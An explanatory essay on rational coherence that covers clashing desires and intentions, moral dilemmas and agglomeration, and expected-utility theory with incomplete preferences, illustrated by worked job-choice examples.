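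They call the good "inconsistent", but they mean "good" in some respect or to some degree. Two opposite options can both be good in this sense without contradiction, though they accept that two such options cannot both be *best*. Their argument therefore doesn't defend every case of opposite desires, but it does explain why a person who sees the situation accurately may have them, whereas contradictory beliefs can't all be accurate.

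### Why intentions must be achievable together

It isn't odd for a person to want to spend Friday evening in Leeds and also want to spend it in Paris, but it is a mistake for her to *intend* to do both when she knows she can't. In his 1987 book, Bratman explains this difference by saying that ordinary desires are "merely potential influencers of action", whereas intentions control what people do.

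Once she intends to go to Leeds, she stops considering other plans for Friday, looks up trains, and perhaps tells her sister to expect her. Bratman, in *Two Faces of Intention*, says that people settle on plans in advance partly to coordinate what they do later, and sometimes settle on one of two equally attractive options. If she settled on both cities, she would buy two tickets and make two promises, then have to waste a ticket and break a promise. Wanting to go to both has no such effects, because she hasn't yet arranged anything.

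A person's intentions must be consistent with one another and with what she believes she can do. She can reasonably want both to play basketball and to finish a chapter when she knows there isn't time for both, but she can't reasonably intend both. She can, however, intend to finish the chapter today while doubting that she will, as long as she doesn't believe that she won't.

Philosophers disagree about whether breaking this rule is always irrational. Bratman (2016) concedes that inconsistent intentions can sometimes seem the better way to pursue one's ends. In one of his examples, a man plays two video games at once, knowing that they are linked so that he can't hit both targets. Aiming at both gives him the best chance of hitting one. Bratman concluded that the man tries to hit each target without strictly intending to. Niko Kolodny goes further, questioning whether the demand for consistency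 is more than a concern for "psychic tidiness".

Bratman replies that consistent plans let people with limited time and attention organise their lives, work with others and govern themselves. This is a good reason to be the sort of person who plans consistently, but it doesn't prove that every inconsistent intention is a failure of reason. The reason is much weaker for desires, which don't commit anyone to anything.

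The contrast also depends on intentions being different from desires. In *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything*, Sinhababu argues that an intention is just a desire paired with a belief. If he is right, the combinations of desires and beliefs that function as plans have to be consistent.

### Two accounts of coherence

In *Coherence as Joint Satisfiability*, Samuel Fullhart and Camilo Martinez try to explain all these requirements together. They argue that a person's attitudes are coherent only if some possible world satisfies all of them and the person's mind is the same in that world. The first three cases below fail the first condition, and the fourth fails the second.

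| Her attitudes | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| She believes that it will rain and believes that it won't. | The beliefs are not both true in any possible world. |
| She intends to be in Leeds, intends to be in Paris, and believes that she can't do both. | If she does both, the belief is false. |
| She intends to go to Paris and believes that she won't. | If she goes, the belief is false. |
| She intends to officiate at a wedding, believes that she won't unless she now intends to get ordained, and has no such intention. | If she officiates and the belief is true, she has an intention that she actually lacks. |

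The word "now" in the last case is essential. If she thinks she could decide next month to get ordained, there is a possible world in which she does so and officiates, so her present attitudes are coherent. The account also implies that failing to draw an obvious conclusion from one's beliefs isn't incoherent unless one cares whether the conclusion is true. This is welcome, since nobody could believe everything that follows from their beliefs.

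Fullhart and Martinez extend the account to someone who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. They assume that preferring A to B involves judging that A is better, all things considered. Of the six ways to rank three things without ties, three agree with two of her preferences and three agree with only one, so none agrees with all of them. A ranking with ties also makes at least one of her judgements false. The argument is sound if "better" always produces an ordinary ranking, but a philosopher who thinks that betterness can be circular would reject that assumption.

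Ordinary desires are a bigger problem for the account. Fullhart and Martinez count the party guest as coherent because she wants to stay only as a means to fun and to leave only as a means to rest. But people also want particular things for their own sake. Suppose a father wants to see his daughter's play and also wants to see his son's match, then learns that they are at the same time. In any world where he sees both, his belief that he can't is false. His attitudes fail the test for the same reason as the intentions about Leeds and Paris, so the account loses the distinction Bratman explained between wanting and intending.

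Fullhart and Martinez accept that even a single desire can make someone seem "genuinely incoherent", if they want something for its own sake and believe that it won't happen. This would include anyone who wants a dying friend to live and knows that he won't. Verdejo, who is otherwise stricter about desire than most philosophers, thinks that people can passionately want what they know to be impossible, such as for someone they love to be immortal. *A Puzzle About Desire* shows that several plausible assumptions, one of which is that an ideally rational agent never wants both a thing and its opposite, imply that such an agent never wants the world to be different from how she believes it is. This implication is a good reason to doubt at least one of the assumptions.

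*Coherence as Joint Satisfiability* avoids the problem by counting a desire as satisfied when its object really is desirable, whether or not the person gets it. Seeing the play and seeing the match can both be desirable, so the father is coherent, and so is the grieving friend. This requires a controversial theory of desire, on which the father's desire to see the play counts as satisfied even if he misses it.

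Alex Worsnip's test handles these cases more simply. It counts attitudes as incoherent if someone fully aware of them would be disposed to give one up, and if that disposition is part of what it is to have attitudes of that kind. A person who notices that she believes two contradictory things will normally drop one, and if she felt no pressure to do so, we would doubt that she believed both. The father who notices the clash between the play and the match still wants to see both. If Williams is right that discovering a clash doesn't in itself weaken a desire, then clashing desires count as coherent on Worsnip's test, and we don't need to redescribe them.

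Fullhart and Martinez object that Worsnip's account is circular. People revise incoherent attitudes because they see that something is wrong with the combination, so the disposition to revise can't be what makes it wrong. This is a serious objection to the account as a definition of incoherence, which is how Worsnip presented it in 2018. But in his 2021 book, published before their objection, he claimed only that the account describes a property that all incoherent attitudes share and that we can use to identify them. As a test for incoherence, the account gives the more plausible answer about desires, while joint satisfiability better explains why contradictory beliefs and incompatible intentions need revising. Worsnip observes in *Coherence* that philosophers use the word in "a bewildering variety of ways". It may be a mistake to expect one definition to cover attitudes that represent the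 world, attitudes that commit a person to changing it, and attitudes that do neither.

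## Conflicting obligations

Someone with two clashing desires can satisfy one and give up the other without doing anything wrong. This seems harder with conflicting obligations, because a person who ought to do each of two things and can do only one will fail to do something she ought to do, whatever she chooses. Philosophers call this a moral dilemma, and many have thought that a morality that allows them must be inconsistent. Kant called a conflict of duties inconceivable. Mill argued that ethics needs a single ultimate principle, because with two, the same act might be right under one and wrong under the other.

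Having only one principle wouldn't prevent dilemmas, however. Sayre-McCord (2013) points out in *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas* that a morality consisting only of "always keep your promises" would produce a dilemma for anyone who has made conflicting promises.

### Two forms of conflict

In "Ethical Consistency", Bernard Williams distinguished two forms of moral conflict. In one, a person ought to do each of two things but can't do both. Beirlaen (2011), in *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, gives the example of Mary, who has promised to meet one friend at the airport and another at a distant gym, both at 7 p.m.

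In the other form, a single act has some features that make it obligatory and others that make it wrong. Williams's example is Agamemnon. A goddess is keeping his fleet from sailing for Troy, and a seer tells him that he must sacrifice his daughter to satisfy the goddess. As a commander he ought to kill her, but as a father he ought not to.

Agamemnon's obligations look inconsistent because it is logically impossible for him to both kill his daughter and spare her. Williams thought this description obscures the source of the conflict. Agamemnon's duty as a commander is to further the expedition, and his duty as a father is to refrain from killing his child. He could do both if no goddess were interfering. Williams therefore recast the case as one like Mary's, in which circumstances prevent someone from fulfilling two duties together.

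Beirlaen thinks we can recast every such case except where a moral code or a body of law explicitly contradicts itself. This seems right even in a fairly hard case. Suppose a woman promises one friend that she will attend a wedding and promises another that she won't. She can't both attend and stay away, but she owes it to each friend to keep her word, and she could have kept her word to both if she had promised something else. As with desires, whether her obligations are inconsistent or merely conflict depends on how we describe them.

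Williams set aside people whose principles are inconsistent under any description, such as a man who thinks he ought not to take part in any blood sport and also thinks he ought to go foxhunting. He doubted that such cases raise interesting questions of their own.

### How the contradiction arises

Mary's situation does not yet involve a contradiction, because neither "she ought to go to the airport" nor "she ought to go to the gym" denies the other. Even "she ought to go" and "she ought not to go" don't strictly contradict each other, because the denial of "she ought to go" is "it is not the case that she ought to go".

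Deriving the contradiction requires two further principles. According to agglomeration, if someone ought to do A and ought to do B, she ought to do both A and B. According to "ought implies can", nobody is obligated to do what she cannot do. In the table, A is meeting the friend at the airport, B is meeting the friend at the gym, and O means "Mary ought to".

| Line | Claim | In symbols | Reason |
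|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mary ought to go to the airport. | O(A) | Her promise to one friend |
| 2 | Mary ought to go to the gym. | O(B) | Her promise to the other |
| 3 | She can't do both. | not Can(A and B) | The distance |
| 4 | She ought to do both. | O(A and B) | Lines 1 and 2, agglomeration |
| 5 | If she ought to do both, she can. | if O(A and B), then Can(A and B) | "Ought implies can" |
| 6 | It is not the case that she ought to do both. | not O(A and B) | Lines 3 and 5 |

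Lines 4 and 6 contradict each other. The distance between the airport and the gym is not in dispute, so avoiding the contradiction requires changing the agglomeration principle, rejecting "ought implies can", or denying that Mary really has both obligations.

### Agglomeration

Williams gave up agglomeration. He argued that someone who understands that she is in Mary's position thinks she ought to do each of the two things, but doesn't think she ought to do both. "Can" works the same way, since Mary can go to the airport and can go to the gym but can't do both. Williams claimed that moral thought looks more realistic without agglomeration, but he didn't claim to have disproved it.

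This describes Mary's thinking well, but agglomeration seems correct when duties don't clash. If she had promised to be at the gym at 7 and the airport at 10, she would naturally conclude that she ought to meet both friends.

John Horty's example of a conscript shows that we sometimes need agglomeration. The law requires Smith to fight in the army or perform alternative service. Smith is a pacifist, and he ought not to fight. It seems to follow that he ought to perform alternative service. The reasoning goes like this:

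1. Smith ought to fight or serve.
2. He ought not to fight.
3. So he ought to do both of these things: fight or serve, and not fight. (This step is agglomeration.)
4. Anyone who fights or serves, and doesn't fight, serves.
5. So he ought to serve.

The last step relies on inheritance, the principle that if someone ought to do something, she also ought to do whatever logically follows from her doing it. Beirlaen points out that the standard rules of deontic logic (the logic of obligation) give no way to reach the conclusion without agglomeration.

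In "Imperative Inference", Williams considers similar reasoning with commands and argues that a commander cannot infer "do y" from "do x or y" and "don't do x". The first command gives permission to do x and the second withdraws that permission, so the commander has changed his mind. But Smith's requirements come from two sources, the law and his pacifism, and neither has changed. Williams also allows that someone who wants to obey two authorities can work out that doing y is the only way to obey both.

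A defender of Williams could say that Smith does not need a further obligation to perform alternative service. He can see that it is the only way to meet both of his obligations, and he can act on that. This makes dropping agglomeration less of a problem, but we still could not infer that Smith ought to perform alternative service, and it seems plainly true that he ought to.

Horty concluded that we need "some degree of agglomeration, but not too much". Beirlaen's solution is to combine two obligations only when the person can meet both. We may combine Smith's obligations because he can avoid fighting and still do what the law requires, but we may not combine Mary's when both meetings are at 7.

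The restricted rule can give absurd results if we describe the duties carelessly. Suppose we say that Agamemnon ought to kill his daughter and ought not to kill her. By inheritance, he then ought to kill her or burn his ships, because if he kills her, he does one or the other. He could burn his ships and spare her, so the rule lets us combine this new obligation with his obligation not to kill her. The conscript's reasoning then implies that he ought to burn his ships. We could derive an obligation to do almost anything else the same way.

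Williams's recasting prevents this. If Agamemnon's duties are to further the expedition and to spare his daughter, we can still infer that he ought to spare her and either further the expedition or burn his ships. But it doesn't follow that he ought to burn his ships, because furthering the expedition without killing her is logically possible, even though the goddess has made it impossible in practice. Beirlaen suggests that writing conflicts this way may avoid the problems that earlier restrictions on agglomeration faced, though he leaves the details for later work.

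The restricted rule also creates more conflicts. If Mary owes £10 to each of three people and has only £20, she can repay any two. The rule therefore gives her three obligations, one to repay each possible pair, and she can meet only one. This is an odd way to describe someone who will leave one debt unpaid, though it isn't a contradiction.

### A contradiction without agglomeration

Restricting agglomeration doesn't remove every threat of contradiction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* derives one from two other principles. The first is that no act is both obligatory and forbidden. The second is that someone who ought to do something also ought to do whatever doing it makes unavoidable. Mary ought to go to the gym, and going there makes being away from the airport unavoidable, so she ought to be away from the airport. But she also ought to be at the airport, so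 being there is both obligatory and forbidden, which the first principle rules out.

The encyclopedia entry describes these principles as more secure than agglomeration and "ought implies can", and advises opponents of dilemmas to rely on them. But the principle about unavoidable results is open to doubt. Someone who ought to drive a neighbour to hospital cannot do so without wearing down her tyres, but it would be strange to say that she ought to wear them down. Similarly, Mary owes it to one friend to be at the gym, but she doesn't owe it to anyone to be away from the airport. We can reject this principle and still keep inheritance, which covers only logical consequences and is all the conscript's reasoning requires.

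Agamemnon's case is harder because killing his daughter is his means of furthering the expedition, not a side effect of it. We usually think that people ought to take the necessary means to what they ought to do. If so, his duty to further the expedition gives him a duty to kill her, and he both ought and ought not to kill her, which is the kind of contradiction Williams redescribed the case to remove. A defender of dilemmas must then either deny that obligations always extend to the necessary means or accept that the same act can be both obligatory and forbidden.

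### Whether "ought" implies "can"

Some philosophers, such as E. J. Lemmon and Roger Trigg, treated dilemmas as counterexamples to "ought implies can". On this view, Mary ought to be in two places at 7, even though she can't be. But this will not persuade anyone who doubts that there are dilemmas, so the principle's critics need an independent argument.

Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argued against the principle that "ought" implies "can". In his example, Adams ought to meet Brown in a bar at 5 p.m. and must leave work by 4:30 to get there in time. At 4:30 he decides to stay at work. From then on he can't meet Brown at 5, so the principle implies that he no longer ought to, which looks like too easy a way to escape an obligation.

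Beirlaen replies that Adams isn't behaving as rationally as morality presupposes, and that if everyone did the same, nobody would ever have to meet an obligation. This is a reason to condemn Adams, but it doesn't settle whether he is still under an obligation at 4:45. A better reply is that he broke his obligation at 4:30, when he could still have kept it. We can blame him for that, and expect him to phone Brown, without supposing that he ought now to do something impossible. Even if the example worked, it would show only that people can't cancel their obligations by making themselves unable to meet them, and many people in apparent dilemmas haven't done that.

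Giving up the principle also makes morality less useful as a guide. Telling Mary that she ought to be in both places doesn't help her decide where to go.

### Whether both obligations stand

The remaining option is to deny that Mary really has both obligations. In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates considers someone who borrowed a weapon from a friend who has since gone mad. Repaying debts matters, but nearly everyone agrees that the borrower shouldn't return the weapon yet, because protecting people from harm matters more here.

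W. D. Ross treated all moral conflicts in this way. He held that promises, debts and the needs of others give us *prima facie* duties, which often conflict. A prima facie duty becomes an actual duty only if nothing more important overrides it, and actual duties never conflict. He didn't think one type of duty always takes priority, since a serious promise can matter more than preventing a slight harm. Earl Conee was even firmer, writing that a conflict between absolute obligations "is absolutely, unconditionally, and not merely prima facie incredible."

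On this view, line 1 or line 2 of the derivation is false, so the contradiction never arises. An overridden duty can still have effects. Ross thought that someone who breaks a trivial promise in order to help a person in need should make it up to the person they promised. Regret doesn't show that the overridden duty was still in force, because a further step is required to explain why anyone should regret not acting on a defeated reason. Fives (2024) makes this objection to Williams in *Moral Obligation as a Conclusive Reason*.

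Some philosophers who deny that moral dilemmas exist make an exception for people who create them by their own wrongdoing. Alan Donagan, for example, accepted that a person who knowingly makes two conflicting promises may be unable to avoid doing wrong. Thomas Hill thought that morality should tell people how to act rightly from now on, however they got into their situation.

Ross's account is less helpful when neither duty is more important. In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, a guard at a Nazi concentration camp makes Sophie choose which of her two children will live, and tells her that both will die if she refuses. The same principle requires her to save each child, and a principle can't override itself. Philosophers who deny that moral dilemmas exist usually say that Sophie has only one obligation, which is to save one child *or* the other. We think the same way about a rescuer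 who can reach only one of two drowning people, since few would say that she does wrong whichever person she saves.

Sayre-McCord gives a moral argument for this answer. He thinks the formal arguments cannot settle the dispute, because a defender of dilemmas can always reject one of the principles. He objects that Sophie is a victim, and that calling her a wrongdoer misrepresents her. If a god gave people commandments they couldn't jointly obey, and then condemned them for disobeying, they would have a legitimate complaint.

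For any moral theory under which dilemmas are possible but demanding the impossible is unfair, Sayre-McCord constructs a "fairer counterpart" that is the same except in dilemmas. If someone ought to do A and ought to do B under the original theory, but can't do both, then under the counterpart she ought to do A or B. The counterpart keeps the original's values and removes the impossible demand, so it is better by the original's own standards. He concludes that we should not believe in dilemmas.

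An obvious objection is that this describes a better morality than the one we have. Sayre-McCord illustrates the objection with a group of friends who spend the day working out what the law is and the evening designing fairer laws. The evening's work gives them no reason to revise their account of the actual law. He replies that morality is different, because finding one set of principles morally better than another gives us reason to think the worse set was never the true one.

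This is a reasonable view for someone who thinks the true moral principles are those with the best claim to our allegiance, but it will not convince someone who thinks moral facts hold whether or not they are fair. The argument also needs the premise that nothing favours the original theory over its counterpart. Someone who thinks each of Sophie's children has a claim on her that no exception could cancel will reject that premise.

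Sayre-McCord's argument applies only to wrongdoing in a strong sense, meaning acts that deserve blame or guilt, and he accepts that it loses force as the judgement becomes less serious. Sophie could therefore have failed to give one child something she owed without deserving blame. Obligations can certainly conflict in this weaker sense, and even Ross agreed that prima facie duties do.

### Consistent rules and useful rules

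In 1980, Ruth Barcan Marcus proposed that a set of moral rules is consistent if there is some possible world in which people can obey all of them in all the circumstances that arise there. This test applies joint satisfiability to rules. In *Interpersonal Moral Conflicts*, McConnell (1988) describes a teacher whose promise to meet a student conflicts with his duty to help an accident victim. His rules are consistent, because he could have followed both if the accident had not happened. The man who condemns all blood sports but feels obliged to hunt foxes has inconsistent rules.

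Marcus's test shows that duties can conflict even when the rules are consistent, but it is easy to pass. McConnell describes a defence lawyer who must keep her client's disclosures confidential and must also inform the court if the client commits perjury. These rules are consistent because both can be followed in a possible world where clients never commit perjury, but that doesn't help a lawyer decide what to do when her client has just lied to the court.

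Even rules that look contradictory can pass this test. "Return everything you borrow" and "never return anything you borrow" are consistent because nobody breaks either rule in a world without borrowing. Requiring a world in which each rule applies to somebody at least once would exclude this pair. But a moral code could pass that stricter test and still impose conflicting obligations on people every day in the actual world.

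McConnell suggests that philosophers who want to exclude dilemmas are looking for a moral theory that guides action as well as being consistent. A theory can fail to guide action by recommending incompatible acts, as in a dilemma, or by recommending nothing.

A theory may also give each person clear guidance but place conflicting obligations on different people. Act utilitarianism requires each person to do whatever has the best consequences, which McConnell takes to mean the best foreseeable consequences. Suppose Sally and Frank have each promised a daughter a particular doll for her birthday tomorrow. The only shop that sells the doll has one left, and neither parent knows about the other. The theory requires each of them to buy it. Neither faces a dilemma, but they can't both do what the theory requires.

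A code that required only silence and celibacy might avoid conflicts between different people's obligations, but ordinary morality requires much more, and people constantly affect one another. McConnell thinks this puts the burden of proof on anyone who says an adequate moral theory must rule out such conflicts.

### Conflict and moral realism

Williams thought that moral conflict counts against some forms of moral realism, roughly the view that moral judgements describe facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Bernard Williams*, he argued in "Consistency and Realism" (1966) that reason requires people to see conflicts between beliefs as ultimately removable, but doesn't require them to see ethical conflicts this way.

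The author in the preface paradox has to accept that at least one of his beliefs is mistaken. Agamemnon, by contrast, may believe that he really ought to further the expedition and really ought to spare his daughter, without expecting either judgement to be mistaken. If moral judgements had to match the facts in just the way ordinary beliefs do, we might expect a moral conflict to be a sign of error too. Williams concluded that any realism about ethics must be weaker than realism about ordinary matters of fact, though he didn't deny that moral judgements can be true.

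In her reply, "Moral Realism and Moral Dilemma" (1983), Philippa Foot agreed that, on one understanding of obligation, a person can have two obligations that she can't reconcile. But she argued that the same is true of social engagements. If someone has accepted two invitations for Friday evening, it is a plain fact that she has each engagement, even though she can't keep both.

Foot's reply is strong because it separates what the obligations require from the judgements that they exist. Mary can't go to both the airport and the gym, but "she ought to go to the airport" and "she ought to go to the gym" can both be true if we give up one of the principles that led to the contradiction. A realist has to say that true moral judgements are consistent with one another, but not that a person can always act on all of them. The reply therefore protects realism, although Agamemnon still can't meet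 both of his obligations.

Foot answered a second argument, about conflicts that nobody could resolve. Williams observed that someone may have equally good reasons for and against doing something, but suggested that there can't be equally good reasons for believing and disbelieving the same claim. Foot denied that this undermines realism about reasons. She compared such cases with claims that we can equally well assert or deny on different grounds. We might say that a country is large, judging by its area, or that it isn't, judging by its population, and both are matters of fact.

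The comparison between obligations and engagements works best for duties that come from promises and roles. Having two engagements on Friday doesn't settle where a person should go, and in this respect engagements resemble Ross's prima facie duties. The comparison doesn't show that two obligations could still conflict after she had taken everything into account. A realist who agrees with Ross will deny that this ever happens, and will say that someone who seems to face such a conflict has either misjudged one of the obligations or is free to choose between them.

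## Combining several values in one ranking

A person can know which option she prefers overall even when choosing it means giving something up. She can weigh the competing considerations and rank her options by the result. In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern identified four conditions under which choosing by such a ranking amounts to maximising a single quantity, however many things she cares about.

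### The four axioms

The conditions, usually called axioms, concern preferences between gambles. A gamble gives each of several outcomes a known probability. A certain outcome counts as a gamble in which that outcome has probability 1. Calling the gambles L, M and N, the axioms are:

- Completeness: of any two gambles, she prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if she ranks L at least as high as M, and M at least as high as N, she ranks L at least as high as N.
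- Independence: mixing L and M with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, doesn't change which of them she prefers.
- Continuity: if she prefers L to M and M to N, there is some probability p at which she is indifferent between having M and having a gamble that yields L with probability p and N otherwise.

Completeness is more plausible for some options than for others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* suggests that it is reasonable to expect complete preferences between investment portfolios, but less reasonable to expect someone to compare two more people learning to read with two more people reaching the age of sixty. Its plausibility also depends on what "preference" means. Some economists use the word for whatever a person would choose, which makes her preferences automatically complete because she has to choose something. If a preference is instead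 a judgement that one option is more desirable, she may not have made one.

A forced choice is therefore weak evidence of a preference. Someone who has to pick between two options she can't compare may pick at random, and pick differently next time. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon show in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) that she will then appear less than fully rational if a machine treats each of her choices as a preference.

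A coin flip illustrates independence. Suppose a woman prefers job A to job B. She should then prefer "A if heads, C if tails" to "B if heads, C if tails", since she gets C on tails either way. Many people break this rule in a pair of choices devised by Maurice Allais, but the reasoning behind it is hard to dismiss entirely.

### What the theorem proves

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u, giving each outcome a number, such that she ranks L at least as high as M exactly when

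p₁u(O₁) + p₂u(O₂) + … ≥ q₁u(O₁) + q₂u(O₂) + …

Here O₁, O₂ and so on are the outcomes, the p's are their probabilities under L, and the q's are their probabilities under M. Each side is an expected utility, which is the average of the utilities weighted by probability.

The encyclopedia entry's example of three holidays shows how to assign the numbers. Someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We give the best outcome, Cardiff, a utility of 1 and the worst, Amsterdam, a utility of 0. By continuity, some gamble between Cardiff and Amsterdam is exactly as good to her as Bangkok. If that gamble gives her a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, then Bangkok has a utility of 3/4.

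Suppose someone offers her a coin toss between Bangkok and Amsterdam. By independence, we can replace Bangkok with the gamble she likes equally well, which leaves her with a 3/8 chance of Cardiff and a 5/8 chance of Amsterdam. We can reduce any other gamble on the three holidays to a chance of Cardiff in the same way. She prefers whichever gamble gives her the larger chance of Cardiff, and that chance is the gamble's expected utility.

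The starting point and the unit of the scale are arbitrary. Utilities of 1, 4 and 5 would represent her preferences as well as 0, 3/4 and 1, because Bangkok is still three quarters of the way up. But we can't stretch the scale unevenly without misdescribing her attitude to gambles. If we knew only how she ranked outcomes that are certain, any numbers in the right order would do, and averaging them would be meaningless. For example, an even chance of outcomes numbered 2 and 4 averages 3, while an even chance of 0 and 5 averages 2.5. If we relabel the 5 as 10, which keeps the order, the second average becomes 5 and is now the higher of the two.

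The theorem doesn't show that anyone's preferences satisfy the axioms or ought to, and it doesn't imply that people carry numbers in their heads. Von Neumann and Morgenstern remarked that they had practically defined utility as the thing whose expected value it makes sense to calculate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* similarly notes of a later theorem by Leonard Savage that the utilities and probabilities derived from a person's preferences need not match her actual desires and beliefs, although such a match might best explain why her preferences have this pattern.

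Having a utility function doesn't make someone selfish or greedy either. The outcomes can include other people's welfare, and utility doesn't have to rise in proportion to money, so a person who keeps £1,000 instead of taking a 20% chance of £10,000 may still be maximising expected utility. Finally, utility numbers can't be compared between people. Two travellers could have identical preferences over every gamble on the three holidays, even if one would love Cardiff and the other would only dislike it less than the alternatives.

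### Three jobs

Suppose a woman is choosing between three jobs and cares about pay, interest and time with her family. She scores each job out of 10 on each of these and gives pay a weight of 0.5, interest 0.3 and family time 0.2.

| Job | Pay | Interest | Family time | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 3 | 6 | 6.6 |
| B | 6 | 9 | 3 | 6.3 |
| C | 3 | 6 | 9 | 5.1 |

Job A's total, for instance, is 0.5 × 9 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.2 × 6 = 6.6. Ranking the jobs by their totals, she puts A first, B second and C third. She would like A's pay, B's interest and C's family time, but no job has all three. Her values conflict but still give her a complete and transitive ranking, so conflict between values is not enough to make them incoherent.

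If she uses the totals as utilities when she considers gambles, she also satisfies independence and continuity. B's total is four fifths of the way from C's to A's, so she would be indifferent between B and a gamble with an 80% chance of A and a 20% chance of C. A more cautious person might agree with every total and still prefer the certainty of B to that gamble. Her utilities would then be different numbers in the same order.

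Adding up weighted scores is only one way to combine values. It assumes that a point of pay is worth 1⅔ points of interest to her, whatever the rest of the job is like. Someone who cared much less about pay once the rent was covered would need a more complicated formula. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem allows for this, because it requires only that each outcome as a whole has a utility.

She may take job A and still be sorry that the work is dull. James Griffin gave a simpler example. Someone who much prefers vanilla ice cream may choose two scoops of it over one scoop of chocolate and still feel that the vanilla doesn't replace the chocolate. A person can therefore have a definite ranking and still want what she gave up, so regret is poor evidence that she couldn't compare her options.

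### When no single weighting is right

The difficulty comes if the woman can't settle on her weights. Weights of 0.5 for pay, 0.3 for interest and 0.2 for family time might seem reasonable to her, but so might 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and nothing she knows or cares about favours one set over the other. She might then count an option as better only if it scores higher under both sets of weights. The table also includes a version of job A whose pay score is 9.5 instead of 9.

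| Job | Total when pay counts most | Total when interest counts most |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6.6 | 5.1 |
| A with a pay rise | 6.85 | 5.2 |
| B | 6.3 | 6.6 |
| C | 5.1 | 6.3 |

Of the three original jobs, only B and C can now be ranked, because B scores higher than C under both weightings. A scores higher than both B and C under one weighting and lower than both under the other. The pay rise improves A, since its total goes up under both weightings, but the improved job still can't be ranked against B.

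This last result shows that A and B were not equally good to her. If they had been, anything better than A would also have been better than B. Ruth Chang named this the small-improvement argument. In its general form:

1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A slightly improved version of A is better than A.
3. The improved version is not better than B.
4. So A is not better than B, worse than B, or equally good.

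Joseph Raz gave the example of a person who could succeed as either a lawyer or a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, and slightly improving the legal career doesn't seem to make it better than the musical one. Similar arguments about preference came earlier. According to *Incommensurable Values* (Andersson and Hsieh, 2025), Savage hinted at one in 1954, and R. Duncan Luce presented a version in 1958 that he credited to Howard Raiffa.

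Some improvements would still decide the matter. If the woman's employer made job A much more interesting, raising its interest score from 3 to 7, A would beat B 7.8 to 6.3 when pay counts most and 7.1 to 6.6 when interest counts most. A pay rise alone could not do this, because even with a perfect score for pay, A would lose 5.3 to 6.6 when interest counts most.

### Sets of utility functions

Each column in the table gives a complete ranking, and the woman prefers one option to another exactly when every column ranks it higher. Economists have shown that a very general class of incomplete preferences can be described this way.

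Von Neumann and Morgenstern admitted that a person may not always be able to decide which of two alternatives she prefers. They thought a theory without completeness would lead to "a many-dimensional vector concept of utility", which they considered more complicated and less satisfactory. They never published the details.

The economist Robert Aumann developed such a theory in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962). He looked for a single function that would respect whatever preferences a person does have. If she prefers one gamble to another, the preferred gamble must have a higher expected utility, and if she is indifferent, the two expected utilities must be equal. But a higher expected utility doesn't imply that she has a preference, because the function assigns numbers even to options she can't compare. One of his theorems was false as stated. In a 1964 correction, Aumann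 showed that it holds under a stronger form of the continuity assumption, or when a finite number of linear functions define the preferences.

Averaging the woman's two totals gives a function of Aumann's kind, with B at 6.45, A at 5.85 and C at 5.7. The averages correctly put B above C, but they also put B above A, a preference she doesn't have. Someone who saw only the averages couldn't tell which of the rankings were hers.

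Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, kept this information by using a whole set of utility functions, U. They proved that, if her preferences are transitive and satisfy independence and a slightly stronger form of continuity, there is a set U such that

she ranks L at least as high as M if and only if L's expected utility is at least as high as M's for every u in U.

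The proof covers any finite number of outcomes and many infinite ranges, such as all sums of money between £0 and £1 million. If her preferences are also complete, one function is enough, and the result reduces to the original theorem. Different sets of functions can represent the same preferences. For example, adding a weighting halfway between the woman's two would change nothing, because it ranks one option above another whenever both of them do. Dubra and colleagues showed that two sets represent the same preferences exactly when adding every function that would change nothing to each set produces the same largest set.

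The two approaches also lead to different choices. Maximising the average would require the woman to take job B. With the whole set, she can take either A or B, since neither is worse than any alternative. Despite the gaps in her ranking, she should rule out C, because B is better on both weightings.

A set of functions can also be applied to a puzzle about risk that Caspar Hare raised. Suppose a coin will decide the woman's job. One scheme gives her A with a pay rise on heads and B with a pay rise on tails, while the other gives her plain B on heads and plain A on tails. Both schemes give her an even chance of A and an even chance of B, but the first adds a pay rise to each job. However the coin lands, though, she will be unable to rank the job she gets under one scheme against the job she would have had under the other, so it may seem that she can't rank the schemes either. If B's pay rise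 is also half a point, the first scheme scores higher, by 6.7 to 6.45 when pay counts most and by 5.95 to 5.85 when interest counts most. Hare agrees that she should take the extra pay. Other philosophers doubt that she must, but to reject this ranking they have to reject the representation and at least one of the axioms behind it.

Some gaps in a ranking come from a person's beliefs rather than her values. The woman might be sure how much pay matters to her but unable to say how likely job A's employer is to go bankrupt. *Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty* (Ok, Ortoleva and Riella, 2012) separates indecisiveness about beliefs from indecisiveness about tastes. It models the first with one utility function and several probability distributions over the possible events, and the second with one probability distribution and several utility functions. Someone who can't choose between two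 jobs may therefore need to know more about them before anyone concludes that her values are incomplete.

Many decision theorists don't regard incomplete preferences as irrational. In their view, rationality constrains the judgements a person makes but doesn't require her to make one about everything. Most decision theorists accept a weaker requirement, proposed by Richard Jeffrey, that it must be possible to fill the gaps without breaking the other rules. The woman meets this requirement because she could place A above B, between B and C, or below C, and some weighting she finds reasonable would produce each order.

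### Why there might be gaps

One explanation for such gaps is that there are several basic kinds of value. Isaiah Berlin argued that ultimate values such as liberty and equality can conflict, and that there is no common standard for deciding how much of one is worth how much of another. His view, called value pluralism, would explain why a choice between religious seclusion and parenthood might have no best answer.

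But pluralism doesn't guarantee gaps. The woman had three values and no gaps when she was content with a single weighting, so to show that there are gaps, a pluralist also has to argue that no weighting is correct. Gaps can also arise without pluralism. As Chang observes, someone who thought pleasure was the only value might still be unable to compare a small amount of a refined pleasure with a large amount of a crude one. Whether there are gaps depends on whether there is a right rate of exchange, which the number of values doesn't determine.

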